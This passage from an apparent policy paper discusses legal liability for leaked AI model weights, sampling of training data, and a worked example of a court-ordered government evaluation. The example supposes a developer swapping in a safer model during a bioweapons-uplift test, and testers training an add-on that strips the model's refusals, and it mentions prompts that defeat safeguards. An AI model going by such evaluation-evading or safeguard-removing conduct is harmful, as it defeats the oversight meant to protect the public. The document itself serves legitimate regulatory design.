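The company Jerome Stevens sued the US government for more than $1.3 billion. American law allows claims for many wrongs by federal employees, but not for "discretionary" decisions based on public policy. In 2005, the appeals court let the company's claims over the leak go ahead because federal law forbade the disclosure, so officials had no discretion to make it. The court didn't decide whether the company was owed any money.

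A developer whose weights were stolen by hackers would have a harder case. The government could argue that deciding how much to spend on security is a policy choice. That argument would be hard to make if a binding rule required the holder to keep the weights offline and somebody connected them to a network. Precise written conditions therefore improve the developer's chance of compensation as well as its security. The law on such claims also doesn't cover the acts of the government's independent contractors, so the developer might have to sue the company running the laboratory.

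A developer may not own what officials discover by testing its model, such as a prompt that defeats its safeguards. Vanda, another drug company, claimed that the FDA had taken its property by revealing secrets to makers of generic drugs. A court rejected the claim in January 2025, partly because the FDA itself had worked out some of the specifications at issue. Vanda's appeal was still pending in late November 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. United States*. The same reasoning could apply to test findings, so the order should make them confidential whoever owns them.

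The EU must compensate people for damage its institutions cause unlawfully. Stanley Adams exposed illegal practices at the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, and the Commission then let the company identify him. In 1985 the Court of Justice held the Commission liable to Adams but halved his compensation because he was partly at fault. A developer seeking compensation for a leak would have to prove that the Commission committed a sufficiently serious breach of the rules and that the leak came from its copy, which is difficult if several organisations held the same file. Giving each holder a slightly different version could help trace a leak, but the hashes of those versions would no longer match the deployed model's.

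Escrow contracts commonly cap the agent's liability, often at far less than a frontier model cost to train. Any compensation would go to the developer, not to people harmed by someone using a stolen model.

### Taking less training data

An authority looking for particular works or people in the training data can search it on the developer's premises instead of taking a copy. Comparing hashes is faster and avoids carrying the works themselves in or out, but it finds only exact copies.

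Random sampling suits questions about proportions. For example, a regulator that finds no medical details in 3,000 random records can be about 95% confident that fewer than one record in 1,000 contains any. At ten kilobytes each, those records take up 30 megabytes, a tiny fraction of a 100-terabyte collection.

To keep the developer from choosing the sample, the regulator should pick records using random numbers after the developer has filed a hash of its complete list of records. A dishonest developer could leave files off the list, so the regulator should compare the list's total size with the training logs. Sampling is unlikely to find one book among billions of records, so that requires a search.

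### A worked example

Suppose a regulator discovers that a developer swapped in a safer model during a test of whether its model would help with biological weapons. The real model is too large for any available enclave. A court approves an order for 3,000 random training records and a working copy of the weights, which fill one terabyte (a trillion parameters at one byte each). A national laboratory will hold the weights, and a government AI institute will test them. The staffing and times below are illustrative.

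| Working days | What happens | Who does it | Person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | The regulator gives its reasons, the developer comments and the court decides | A lawyer and an engineer, half their time | 10 |
| 6–10 | Outside specialists try to steal a dummy file from the laboratory | Two specialists | 10 |
| 11 | The weights arrive and everyone checks the hash | Two custodians and one person each from the developer and an escrow agent | 4 |
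| 12–31 | The institute tests the model | Two custodians and two testers | 80 |
| 32–36 | The regulator drafts its findings and the developer marks its secrets | A lawyer and a tester | 10 |
| 37 | The laboratory destroys its copies | Two custodians and one person from the developer | 3 |

The process takes 117 person-days over about seven and a half weeks. The two custodians do roughly a third of the work, mostly watching other people.

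At 500 megabytes a second, copying the one-terabyte file takes about 33 minutes, and calculating its hash takes another 33. An engineer also checks the file against the deployed model, because this developer has cheated before. The escrow agent takes a second, sealed copy in case the developer disputes the findings in court. The court, the agent and the developer each hold one share of the key to the sealed copy.

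The laboratory uses one server with eight chips, each with 200 gigabytes of memory. The weights fill 1,000 of the 1,600 gigabytes, which leaves room to run the model. If the server produces 1,000 tokens a second, it can write 30,000 answers of 500 tokens each in just over four hours. The testers spend most of their 20 days writing questions and judging answers.

Fine-tuning needs more planning. Retraining the whole model typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 16 terabytes in total, which would require at least 80 of these chips. The testers instead leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on that removes the refusals. The add-on fits on the same server, and the custodians list it separately in the inventory.

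The regulator's lawyers examine the 3,000 training records in another locked room, on a computer with no access to the weights. They delete the records on day 31, keeping only their counts and the few passages they need as evidence.

On day 37 the inventory lists the courier's drive, the server's internal disks and the add-on. The custodians shred the drives and disks, including the one that held the add-on, while the developer's representative checks the serial numbers. The custodians also destroy the key to the courier's drive. The escrow agent keeps the sealed copy until the last appeal ends, then destroys it in front of the same witnesses.
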